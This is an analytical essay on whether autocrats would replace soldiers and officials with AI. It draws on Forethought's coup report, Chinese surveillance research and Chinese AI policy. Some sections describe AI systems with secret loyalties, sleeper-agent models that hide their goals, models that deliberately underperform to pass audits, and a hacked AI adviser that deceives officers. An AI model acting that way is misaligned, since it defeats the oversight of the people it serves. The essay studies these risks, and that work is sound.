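Kulveit and colleagues also explain why the change would appeal to a government that puts control first. AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not build independent power bases, take bribes or defy orders out of conviction. This would suit a ruler worried about coups, but successful control is a big condition. Kulveit and colleagues do not expect rulers to be safe either, and describe a future in which officials rely on AI for advice on what laws to pass and how to write them, until the important decisions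 have little to do with citizens "and even politicians".

The argument is a forecast, and no government is yet known to have automated its security forces. It also includes two reasons for states to adopt AI that are unrelated to coups, which are to compete with other countries and to make administration cheaper. An autocrat who buys autonomous weapons may therefore be responding only to foreign threats.

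### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is a report from Forethought, a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI. It examines how a small group or one person could use AI to take over a country. The systems it considers outperform the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and can run robots able to replace soldiers. Its recommendations are for democracies, but it argues that autocracies face the danger too. The report identifies three risk factors.

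Soldiers and officials can each refuse an order, which spreads power among them, but developers could build AI systems to obey one leader without question. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, since many people would want military systems to follow the law. But a head of state can claim the systems' obedience as commander-in-chief, and a war can rush the decision. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when two authorities disagree about what is legal. In one scenario from Forethought's report, an army buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule about which comes first, so they carry out some illegal orders. An autocrat would meet less resistance than a president in that scenario, because he can demand obedience outright.

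Another risk factor is a secret loyalty, where an AI system covertly serves someone other than the institution that uses it. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI project is most likely to build one in, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government could also do it. Researchers have already built demonstration models, called "sleeper agents", that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

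When its report came out in April 2025, Forethought believed it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because this took a lot of technical work and developers could train only crude deception into models. It expected this to change as AI systems took over AI research, leaving fewer people to notice. A disloyal executive could then tell one generation of models to build the same loyalty into the next, and the models that eventually reached the army would have it from the start. Detection methods will improve too, so people hiding loyalties may not stay ahead of those looking for them.

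The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release the ones that are best at hacking or designing weapons. If AI also replaces most of a lab's researchers, only a few executives or officials may be left with full access. They could use these models to break into the army's systems or design weapons in secret.

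Plotters could also use AI to deceive officers. In another scenario, most of an army relies on one AI system for strategic advice. A few plotters hack it and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Unlike an AI system acting on its own, this one would have human help and users who already trusted it.

A workforce loyal to one leader appeals to an autocrat as long as he is that leader. But the AI systems could be secretly loyal to someone else. Exclusive access to advanced AI also helps whoever has it, so the head of a lab with much better systems than the autocrat's would be a rival center of power. Forethought's case rests on reasoning and hypothetical scenarios, and much of it depends on AI that can fully replace soldiers. It is more persuasive about what an AI-enabled coup would require than about how likely one is.

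### When a ruler should prefer the machine

The earlier survival formula for human subordinates, (1 − b)(1 − t(1 − r)), can also be used to compare them with a machine. The numbers are again illustrative. Suppose the machine is as able as the best subordinate, so its chance of repelling an outside threat (r) is 0.9.

When the outside threat is low (t = 0.1), the ruler's best human choice is the loyal but weak subordinate, who gives him a 0.90 chance of survival. The machine is a better choice only if the ruler believes its chance of betrayal (b) is under about 0.09. When the threat is high (t = 0.5), the best human choice is the able subordinate, who betrays with probability 0.15. The machine has the same ability, so it is a better choice if the ruler believes b is under 0.15.

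A machine can turn against the ruler because it fails, through an error or a disposition it acquired in training, or because its operators misuse it. If the chance of failure is 0.03, the chance of misuse is 0.08, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.97 × 0.92), or about 0.11.

| Who protects the ruler | Chance of survival, low threat | Chance of survival, high threat |
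|---|---|---|
| Loyal but weak subordinate | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Able subordinate | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Machine, counting only its own failures | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Machine, counting misuse by operators too | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The ruler in this example keeps loyal humans when the threat is low and switches to the machine when the threat rises above about 0.15. He would not start to prefer an able human until it reached 0.26, so a moderately worried ruler might trust a machine before he trusted a talented general.

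Better engineering would make little difference. Under low threat, a machine that never failed but had operators as risky as before would outperform the loyal humans by less than one percentage point. The ruler would gain more by making the operators safer. If the chance of misuse fell below about 0.06, he would prefer the machine at either level of threat, even if it failed as often as before.

Refusals like those of 1989 and 1991 strengthen the case for the machine. If an able subordinate would stand aside four times out of ten, he is worse under high threat than the weak one, and a ruler who relies on people has a 0.71 chance of survival. The machine's advantage then grows from about 0.04 to about 0.14. But an enemy who found a flaw in the machines might disable most of them at once, so 0.9 may be too high.

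The ruler also has to rely on his judgment of the operators' loyalty, and operators who plan to betray him will try to appear loyal.

### From many soldiers to a few operators

A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines still depends on people, but on far fewer of them. Anyone who wanted to use Xu's 15,000 soldiers against the leadership would have had to win over many officers and hope the rest went along. Perhaps only a few dozen engineers could change the instructions or weights of a military AI system, and two or three of them might do it without the others noticing.

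This makes a plot much easier to hide. If each approach carries the 5 percent risk of exposure used earlier, a plot that needs three approaches stays secret about 86 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for one that needs forty. The 0.08 in the example would probably not stay constant either, because an operator could gain more by misusing the machines as they ran more of the state.

Obedient machines would also obey a successful impostor. The plotters of August 1991 included the defense minister and the head of the KGB, who normally gave orders to the troops and to Alpha Group. They announced that Gorbachev was ill and that his vice president had taken over. Human officers stalled, and Gorbachev was back in Moscow within days. Machines built to obey whoever held the proper codes would probably have attacked the parliament at 6 p.m. as planned. The soldiers' reluctance helped to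 keep the sitting president in office until the country broke up in December, whereas in 1989 soldiers' consciences had been a problem for the people in power.

A ruler who removes every soldier capable of refusing orders also removes the people most likely to stop a coup, which is a problem for the whole case for replacement.

### Dividing control among several operators

Forethought recommends that armies use AI from several independent developers and spread command over several officials, so that nobody controls enough machines to stage a coup. An autocrat could divide suppliers and command in the same way but keep final authority for himself.

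Requiring two operators to approve each important order could greatly reduce the risk of betrayal. If each would misuse the system 8 percent of the time, independently of the other, the chance that both would is only 0.64 percent. With the machine's own failures included, the total chance of betrayal falls to about 4 percent, and the ruler prefers the machine even when the threat is low. Waiting for two approvals slows the force's response, but in this example the resulting loss would have to be severe to cancel the gain.

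Operators may not act independently, since they can plot together, as the Soviet defense minister and the head of the KGB did in 1991. Even if the operators distrust each other, their systems may share weaknesses. Forethought warns that if one project's AI is far ahead of the rest, its systems may design most of the army's equipment and reuse the same software, so a few flaws could let an attacker into nearly everything.

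### Checking for hidden loyalties

A ruler could also have experts investigate whether a model has hidden objectives, which Forethought calls an alignment audit. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally also the code, its change history and the logs. Inserting a secret loyalty may require unusual techniques, which are much easier to find with this access than by questioning the finished model.

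An auditor with weaker AI than the developer's may miss a well-hidden loyalty. A disloyal model could put great effort into passing the tests, and could also deliberately perform badly to hide how capable it was. Audits done when the army buys a system may come too late if the models that helped build it were already disloyal.

Forethought wants the auditors to be independent of the developer, but an autocrat will want them to depend on him. People he chooses for loyalty may not understand the systems they inspect, just as Beria did not understand plutonium. Auditors skilled enough to find a secret loyalty may also be skilled enough to insert one, and they have access to every system he relies on. Using them slightly enlarges the group of people he must trust and moves some of the danger to the auditors.

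### Giving the ruler direct command

The ruler might try to do without trusted intermediaries by having the machines take important orders only from him. Forethought considers a system's command structure flawed if one person can order it to stage a coup. An autocrat already in power would see that control as the reason to buy the machines.

An autocrat could hold the keys himself, but he would need other people to train the models, run the data centers and install the updates. The engineers who maintain the system that recognizes his key or voice can also change which keys or voices it accepts. He also could not personally direct every police station in the country, so he would have to delegate some authority, and each delegate could misuse the machines under their control.

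The ruler also needs a rule for what happens when he can't give orders. Gorbachev's captors cut him off from the nuclear command system, and Hafez al-Asad's illness set off a struggle over who would succeed him. If the machines stop when they lose contact with the ruler, plotters can disarm him by cutting his communications. Passing command to a deputy instead gives the deputy a reason to cut them. Direct command reduces the chance that an intermediary will misuse an order, but it makes the ruler's link to the machines a simple target for any plotter.

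A ruler could also train the machines to refuse orders for a coup. Forethought recommends this for democracies, where it says systems should follow the law even if a military leader insists that an illegal order is legal. Such machines might have refused the plotters in 1991. But they would need a standard for judging orders, and that standard could also lead them to refuse the ruler when he told them to fire on a crowd. He could have them treat his own orders as lawful by definition, but then their protection against an impostor would again depend on whether they could tell who was giving the orders.

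### The danger of the transition

Even if a machine army would be perfectly safe for an autocrat once complete, the transition is dangerous because the people being replaced still have weapons. Forethought expects automation to come in stages, which would give officers time to see that their jobs are next. De Bruin found that regular armies can resent any new security force. An AI force would give them a stronger grievance because it would make them unnecessary, whereas an ordinary presidential guard usually only competes with them for money and status.

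McMahon and Slantchev's model, which they did not apply to AI, can illustrate how the prospect of replacement could provoke a coup. In their example with a strong enemy, a general stays loyal because loyalty is worth 0.125 to him and a coup 0.10. If he learns that machines will soon replace him, and his expected reward for serving the ruler drops from 0.25 to 0.10, the value of loyalty falls to 0.05 and he rebels.

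The machines could also deter the general by making the ruler's guards stronger. In the same example, he stays loyal despite his poor prospects if the guards become about 1.7 times as strong as before. So it matters a great deal whether the guards grow stronger before the officers lose hope. If a ruler announced a plan to automate the whole army and then took five years to do it, the officers would lose hope first.

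He would do better to begin with a small automated force around the capital. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A few reliable battalions in the right place can also defend a ruler. He might make the change during a foreign crisis, when generals have more reason to stay loyal, or begin with clerks and censors, who are unarmed. But he would still need human soldiers against a large uprising or an invasion, and they will understand that they could be replaced next if the trial succeeds.

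Keeping strong human units as insurance against a failure of the machines would bring back the guardianship dilemma.

The ruler could also promise the officers generous pensions, but an officer who expects AI to replace him has little reason to believe the promise. Officers can count on being paid partly because the ruler will need them again next year, and he won't need them once AI does their jobs. Forethought makes a similar point about a coup leader's allies, whom he could replace with AI systems after they had helped him win. An officer who foresees this has the best chance of preventing it while he still commands troops.

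## What AI in surveillance and armed forces has shown so far

No government is known to have replaced its soldiers with machines, so the best evidence on replacement comes from policing, mostly in China. Chinese police have been buying digital surveillance systems since the early 2000s, and researchers have used police contracts and budgets to measure some of the effects.

### What the police bought after protests

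In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether Chinese local governments buy facial-recognition AI because of unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest. They compared 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. The records of unrest came from GDELT, a database compiled from news reports. They counted both events and contracts for each prefecture (a city and the counties around it) in each quarter.

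When a prefecture had about 18 more unrest events (one standard deviation), its police bought roughly 0.7 more facial recognition contracts in the next quarter (0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more police contracts, so Beraja and colleagues also estimated the effect of unrest on purchases using only the unrest that weather helped to predict. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people protest on a given day, but has no obvious connection with a police department's interest in software. The effect estimated this way was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

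They used the weather again to test whether the systems worked. When conditions favored protest, prefectures whose police had already bought a lot of facial recognition had less unrest than others. An increase of one standard deviation in police facial recognition cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, though the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. AI bought by other public bodies made no clear difference, which suggests that police use mattered, not just having a modern local government. High-resolution cameras had no effect on their own but made facial recognition considerably more effective.

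A year after buying these systems, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs. This is the closest to direct evidence that machines are replacing people in an autocrat's security forces. It only weakly supports the coup-proofing argument, because patrol officers in provincial cities rarely carry out coups. Local officials also bought the systems after citizens had protested, and the study contains no sign that these officials distrusted their own police.

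Police contracts also helped the AI companies that won them. Within two years of its first contract in a prefecture prone to unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Such contracts give these companies a stake in the government's survival, much as import licenses did for Syrian officials.

### Surveillance and political prisoners

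An earlier study, *To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu 2020), suggests that surveillance can make a government spend more on its police. Xu argues that because people hide their opinions, a dictator can't tell committed opponents from mildly dissatisfied citizens and has to keep everyone fairly content, for example with welfare and farm support. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, it is cheaper to arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

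Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police program that began with population databases and internet monitoring and later added street cameras. Counties completed it at different times, so Xu could compare how spending and arrests changed in counties that had the systems and in counties still waiting for them.

The first phase raised county spending on public security by between 3.6 and 11.6 percent, depending on the statistical method. Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly than elsewhere. In the second phase, counties with the new camera systems had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties, almost doubling the average of 0.13. The prisoner figures come from a database kept by a US congressional commission, which can include only the cases the commission learns about.

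By 2017 the difference in political prisoners between the pilot counties and the others had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide, but could not test either idea. The other counties may also have caught up, since the government chose the pilot counties partly to demonstrate the cameras to the rest of the country.

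Security spending can rise while police hiring falls, because a budget pays for equipment as well as officers. The two studies also cover different periods, since Xu's budget data end in 2007 and the contracts Beraja and colleagues studied began in 2013. Still, machines may not make repression as cheap as an autocrat expects.

Both studies cover systems that are now old, and newer work has not replaced their estimates. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance*, argue that monitoring makes Chinese citizens more obedient in everyday matters, but the effect weakens as they get used to being monitored and reconsider the risk of disobeying. *The Party's AI* (2025), by the Australian research institute ASPI, describes AI as transforming the Chinese system of control.

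*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems, including a Chinese police data platform and Russia's Sfera. It finds that rules requiring a person to check the output often fail because users don't follow them. If so, a government could lose the benefit of its subordinates' judgment without replacing any of them. The study does not measure how often this happens.

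### The people behind the cameras

The political scientist Minxin Pei concludes that China's surveillance system still depends mainly on people, after years of reading the yearbooks in which Chinese counties and police departments report their achievements. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he estimates that 9.8 to 15.4 million Chinese, or about 1 percent of the population, act as general informants, mostly without pay. The police recruit other informants separately. Local authorities may assign a team of five to watch one important target around a sensitive date.

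China has few professional secret police for its population. Pei estimates that the domestic political police have 60,000 to 100,000 officers, or one for every 14,000 to 23,000 people. East Germany's Stasi had one full-time employee for every 165 people. At that ratio, China would need about 8.5 million officers.

China also divides the work. The Ministry of Public Security does most of the domestic political spying, while the Ministry of State Security handles ethnic minorities and people suspected of foreign connections. Universities, state companies and neighborhood committees watch their own members. Control of the cameras is divided too, as Pei explains in Kuo (2024), *‘The Sentinel State’*. The Ministry of Public Security runs Skynet, which covers the cities. Local party committees for political and legal affairs run Sharp Eyes, much of which covers the countryside.

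In an interview with Parete (2024), *China's Sentinel State*, Pei says that a single large agency like the Stasi "could ultimately threaten the ruling party itself". Avoiding such an agency for that reason is counterbalancing applied to surveillance. It suggests that a party worried about its secret police would not put one AI system, under one ministry, in charge of all surveillance.

Dividing the work could easily have a financial motive as well as a political one. Companies and universities pay their own security staff, which moves much of the cost off the police budget. Pei infers the political motive from how the system is organized and does not cite an order or a speech in which leaders explain it.

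Pei may also underrate newer technology. In Cheung (2024), *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, he points out that a mask can defeat facial recognition and that aluminum foil can block a phone's signal. Cameras need constant cleaning in a dusty country, and local governments, which pay about 85 percent of the domestic security budget, are short of money. Better AI would not stop foil from blocking a signal, but it could read millions of informants' reports, only about 3 percent of which concern what the police call "enemy intelligence". AI could probably replace the clerks who sort those reports more easily than the neighbors who write them.

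Surveillance helps a ruler whose soldiers might refuse to fire on protesters, as Pei suggested to Kuo. If the police can stop a protest before it grows, the ruler doesn't have to order the army to fire and find out whether it will obey. So far, AI has been more useful for avoiding that order than for replacing the soldiers who might refuse it.

### The officials who switched off Zero Trust

A ruler can also use AI to watch the subordinates he keeps. Chen's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* says that a cloud system in Guizhou province reports the movements of every police officer. The article is mainly about a different system, which its developers called Zero Trust and which the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed with the party's own disciplinary bodies.

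Zero Trust could search more than 150 government databases for signs of corruption, such as new cars, a sudden increase in an official's savings, or government contracts that went to relatives or friends. It estimated the chance of corruption and alerted the authorities if that chance passed a set level. It could also use satellite images to check whether a village had received the road that an official claimed to have built.

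China's Zero Trust system, which used AI to detect corruption among officials, had caught 8,721 of them between 2012 and early 2019. Most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. The system ran in only 30 counties and cities, about 1 percent of the country's administrative area, and mostly in poor, remote places. One researcher said it was limited to these places to avoid provoking resistance from officials, especially the most powerful ones.

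The officials resisted anyway. Mayang county, Li county and the city of Huaihua, all in Hunan province, shut the system down. An official in Xiushui, where it was still running, said that nobody would willingly hand over the necessary data, though people usually gave in under "a bit of pressure". A disciplinary official elsewhere said his office was under enormous pressure for continuing to use it.

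The story relies heavily on unnamed researchers, and the local governments did not comment. Officials may have had better reasons than guilt for opposing Zero Trust. No law authorized a computer to search these databases, and the system was bad at explaining why it suspected someone. Even so, Zero Trust shows a practical difficulty with using machines to control subordinates. It needed data from the people it was watching, and in some places they or their close colleagues could decide whether to keep the system.

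China's leaders did not give up on using AI against corruption. In January 2025 Xi Jinping called for more anti-corruption tools, and new guidelines on AI in public bidding followed, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. That month investigators in Zhejiang province detained a manager of state assets after AI flagged several tenders. He had taken bribes to pay off members of the bid review committees. China Daily (2026) reports that the party's top disciplinary body is now expanding its use of AI and big data. The Zhejiang case comes from a state television series about successful investigations, so it offers little evidence of how often the software is wrong.

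These systems look for bribes, but they could also help with coup-proofing. Pei told Cheung that it is much easier to punish someone for corruption than to accuse him of disloyalty, and that the party's public charges against fallen officials usually put corruption first. If many officials have taken bribes, a system that finds the evidence lets the leadership choose whom to remove. Even loyal local officials have reason to fear such a system.

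### Millions of false alarms

Someone had to decide how high to set Zero Trust's threshold. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". If the threshold is low, the system flags many innocent people, who may become angry enough to oppose the government, but if it is high, the system misses real opponents.

Real opponents are rare, which makes the problem much worse. In their example, a system scans a million people, ten of whom are genuine threats. Suppose "99 percent accurate" means that it flags 99 percent of the threats and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag all or nearly all of the ten threats, along with about 10,000 innocent people. The other rows in this table use invented figures to show how the police could respond.

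| How the police use the system | Threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, as in the example | About 10 | About 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Higher threshold (finds 60% of threats, wrongly flags 0.1% of others) | 6 | About 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Low threshold, then an independent second check that is also 99% accurate | About 10 | About 100 | 9% |

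Raising the threshold removes most of the false alarms, but four of the ten threats then go undetected. False alarms also become unmanageable in a large country. In a population of 1.4 billion, a 1 percent error rate would flag 14 million innocent people. Pei estimates that China's two main watch lists hold between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, and he thinks the system could be overwhelmed if another 1 percent of the population turned to protest.

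Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that better AI cannot solve this seems too strong. As the table shows, a second check that uses different evidence removes nearly all the false alarms. Human officers are too slow to look at 14 million cases twice, but AI agents might not be. The second check will help much less if it repeats the first one's mistakes, for instance because both rely on the same inaccurate police file. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what follows. A few days of extra monitoring that the target never notices will make fewer enemies than an arrest.

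Their other two arguments are harder to answer. People change their behavior when they learn what the system looks for, so a model trained on last year's dissidents may miss this year's. Officials also distort the data, hiding incidents when their superiors demand stability and exaggerating threats when their superiors demand vigilance. Even a more powerful model will learn these distortions if it is trained on their reports.

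In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly misused China's pandemic health codes, the colored labels on people's phones that determined whether they could travel. Customers of several rural banks had lost access to their savings and were planning to protest, so the officials turned the customers' codes red to stop them. The software worked as the officials intended, but the scandal damaged public trust in a system that the national government needed. Later that year, after protests in several cities, Beijing abruptly dropped most of its pandemic restrictions.

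AI surveillance did not prevent an uprising in Iran, and the government still needed large numbers of armed men who were willing to shoot. It had installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but millions of people took to the streets in January 2026. By Anastasopoulos and Lian's account, the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

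False alarms about officers are fewer than those about civilians but more dangerous. A general who learns that a system has wrongly flagged him has a reason to use his troops against the ruler, whereas an innocent shopkeeper on a watch list can do little.

### An army that belongs to the party

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed wing of the Communist Party, not of the Chinese state, and its basic principle is the party's "absolute leadership". In larger units a political commissar shares authority with the commander, and a party committee makes the important decisions. This slows an officer down and makes it hard for him to move his unit secretly.

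Military AI is meant to speed up decisions, which fits poorly with making them by committee. China's 2019 defense white paper said war was moving toward "intelligentized" forms, in which AI would play a large part. Chinese military writers want AI to sort intelligence, suggest plans and coordinate drones faster than a human staff could, but they would usually leave the final decision to a human commander. Armies elsewhere say much the same, so this alone does not show that the Chinese Communist Party fears losing control.

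In 2024 engineers at the PLA's Joint Operations College described an AI program that plays the supreme commander in computer war games. They built it partly because senior commanders rarely had time for simulations. It can make decisions without human help, but public accounts describe it only as a laboratory tool. Giving an AI command of real troops would put the principle of party control over the military in doubt, because the political commissar and party committee would have no human commander to share authority with.

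The PLA also has a reason unrelated to loyalty for wanting AI. For about a decade, its own newspapers have complained that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. A loyal but mediocre commander might benefit greatly from an AI adviser. If such advice works, it would ease the trade-off between loyalty and competence without replacing anyone.

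### The Hefei loyalty test

Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty* reports that a research center in Hefei claimed it could measure Communist Party members' loyalty with facial scans. Such a test would seem to address a ruler's fear of betrayal directly. The center announced it on July 1, 2022, the party's anniversary, and removed the announcement after a public outcry. Asia Financial's *China Taps AI to Gauge ‘Loyalty’ of Party Members*, citing The Times of London, adds that the system also read brain waves and that the researchers had tried it on 43 party members from their own team.

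The system apparently measured how much attention people paid to political education. This is a poor guide to loyalty, because a loyal officer may be bored by a familiar lecture and a plotter has good reason to feign interest. To show that the test worked, the researchers would have needed people they knew to be disloyal, and they are unlikely to have had many. There is no sign that the PLA adopted the system, but the episode shows that Chinese researchers thought their superiors would welcome such a device.

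### Whether the purges affect automation

Xi has relied on a much older method, removing senior commanders. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that the removal of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli on August 28 left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin active on a Central Military Commission that once had seven members. Zhang Shengmin is a longtime political officer who took charge of the army's anti-corruption body in 2017.

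The purges have left gaps lower down as well. Newly promoted generals have taken over important commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers seem to hold many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) says the removals have strengthened Xi's control but raised doubts about whether the army is ready for a war, particularly over Taiwan. Coup-proofing usually involves this trade-off between control and readiness.

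Xi Jinping's distrust of officers and his interest in AI have grown together, so the timing does not show whether removing most of his top generals has made him want machines instead. He purged two former vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission in 2014 and 2015, the government published its national AI plan in 2017, and the present wave of military purges began in 2023. Competition with the United States would explain the investment in AI just as well.

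There is better evidence that purges slow weapons buying, at least for a while. In China, they have hit the officials and companies that buy and build weapons especially hard. Li Shangfu, who lost his post as defense minister in 2023, had previously run the PLA's equipment department. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that the arms revenues of China's largest weapons companies fell by 10 percent in 2024, partly because corruption investigations delayed or canceled contracts. Revenue at Norinco, which makes armored vehicles and has been developing autonomous ones, fell by 31 percent. These figures cover all weapons, so the effect on AI could be smaller. Corruption in arms buying was also a real problem, so not every dismissal reflects a fear of disloyalty.

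The PLA also seems to be automating mainly for war against foreign enemies. At its parade in Beijing in September 2025, it displayed large undersea drones and uncrewed combat aircraft, which would be useful in a war over Taiwan but of little help against a plot in the capital. If Xi wanted machines mainly to protect himself from his officers, he would probably start with the units that guard the leadership and the Beijing garrison, but the government publishes almost nothing about how those units are equipped.

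## Political security in Chinese and Russian doctrine on AI

The Chinese government is secretive about its guard units but publishes a lot about the dangers it sees in AI. Russia's leaders have described their worries about AI in strategies and speeches. These official texts show whether either government has ever described AI, or the people who build it, as a possible usurper. They are weaker evidence than a purchase or an arrest, because officials write them for an audience.

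### The party's safety comes first

Chinese officials use "political security" to mean the safety of Communist Party rule and the political system. It is part of the "overall national security outlook" that Xi Jinping introduced in April 2014. Xi originally listed eleven kinds of security, including economic, cultural and ecological security, and officials have since added newer fields such as AI. By June 2026 a writer in People's Daily (2026), the party's newspaper, was calling AI a "key variable" for national security.

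The Chinese government ranks political security above other kinds in its 2025 white paper on national security. A heading in the chapter on principles calls for putting political security first. The chapter on what the policy supports starts with the party's hold on power and the socialist system, then covers people's well-being, economic development and territory, and ends with emerging fields.

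Political security covers coups, uprisings, foreign subversion and the spread of ideas that the party considers hostile. An official who warns that AI threatens political security may therefore be worried about fake videos rather than a coup.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, applies the same ranking to technology. Article 3 now requires cybersecurity work to follow the party's leadership and Xi's security outlook (Zhang Linghan 2026). Article 20, on AI, is much blander. It commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, improving ethical standards, and strengthening risk monitoring and supervision (Jin Xin 2026). Neither article mentions loss of control over AI.

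### The exam for chatbots

China's main rules for chatbots took effect on August 15, 2023. They require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, along with pornography, ethnic hatred and much else. A company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

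China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in a technical document issued in February 2024. The document lists 31 risks, the first of which is incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Developers have to write banks of questions covering these risks and draw random samples of the questions for the tests.

| What the test checks | Minimum sample | Passing mark |
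|---|---|---|
| Answers contain nothing forbidden | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model refuses questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| The model answers questions it should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, beliefs and history, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything political. A model can also answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and still pass the refusal test. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were putting their own questions on sensitive subjects, such as Xi, to models from companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. A national standard based on the 2024 document took effect in November 2025.

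These tests measure only what a model says to the public. A model secretly loyal to a particular person or group would pass easily, since it would only have to give approved answers until it was needed. The drafters also advised developers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but they set no test for these behaviors.

The 2023 rules also exempt companies and research institutes that do not offer their AI to the public in China. The exemption makes sense if the concern is political content, because a model that only engineers can use will not expose the public to rumors. Rules meant to guard against a rival power center would probably have started with internal systems, because a lab that wanted to use its most capable systems against the government would keep them inside the lab.

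Newer rules cover what chatbots say and how they affect users' feelings. Interim rules on humanlike AI services took effect in mid-July 2026, according to a state engineering center's weekly newsletter (2026). The draft, which regulators published in December 2025, told companies to watch for emotional dependence and to step in when a user was in serious distress. A companion chatbot that millions of people trust could also influence their politics, but the draft was mostly about addiction, children and mental health.

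### Xi's warnings about AI

Xi has made most of his detailed remarks on AI at study sessions of the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so leaders, and outsiders see only summaries. He led sessions on AI in 2018 and on April 25, 2025. At the 2025 session he called for "healthy and orderly" development in a beneficial, safe and fair direction, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025).

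Specialists disagreed about how much had changed since 2018. In a forum on the session published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that Chinese leaders had called AI's risks "unprecedented" for the first time. The summary also gave safety a whole paragraph, when such documents often give it a sentence or two. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how familiar the summary sounded. It did not mention language models, agents or AGI, and the expert who lectured the Politburo was an older specialist in computer vision.

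Xi named no particular technology or scenario in April 2025, so the risks he called "unprecedented" could include almost anything. Wagner and Zhou observed that Chinese regulations at the time dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias, although standards bodies and security experts were increasingly discussing more extreme dangers.

Xi became more specific in 2026. In January he warned at a Politburo session about loss of control, in which no human can reliably correct or stop an AI system, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Forum* on a later speech. But he was discussing future technologies in general. On July 8 he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a shift from warning that AI might go wrong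 to warning that it is going wrong.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, Xi asked, "When machines begin to think, how should humans get along with them?" (People's Daily column, 2026). He then asked how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. A Xinhua commentary (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should be a "trusted tool" and stay "always under human control". He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and called for timely measures to prevent loss of control. Arcesati says this was his first known mention of loss of control as a danger specific to AI.

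Human control of an AI system means that people can correct or stop it, whoever those people serve. A ruler also needs ruler control, which means that the ruler or ruling party can direct and stop the system. An AI system that takes orders from a rebellious general is under human control but not under Xi's. The Chinese Communist Party may not want to draw this distinction in public, since it claims to act for the Chinese people as a whole.

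The question about algorithms in decisions comes fairly close to Yuval Noah Harari's worry that an AI adviser could end up steering a ruler. Arcesati also mentions an essay in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech. It seemed to favor a broad idea of human control, which would preserve people's judgment and power as well as their ability to switch off a machine. But Xi proposed laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, which governments also use for floods and epidemics, and he did not suggest keeping AI away from his own decisions.

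Arcesati is unsure whether Chinese leaders worry about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intended. She sees one hint that they do in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, because an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model's design. Zhang Hongshi (2026), who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, gives a later official reading that does not support this very well. He lists made-up answers, misuse of data and deepfakes among the inherent and application risks, and counts public-safety problems caused by loss of control or malicious use as secondary risks. He wants developers of high-risk systems to keep audit records and have a human ready to take over. Zhang is a provincial official explaining Xi's words after the fact, so he may not know what Xi meant either.

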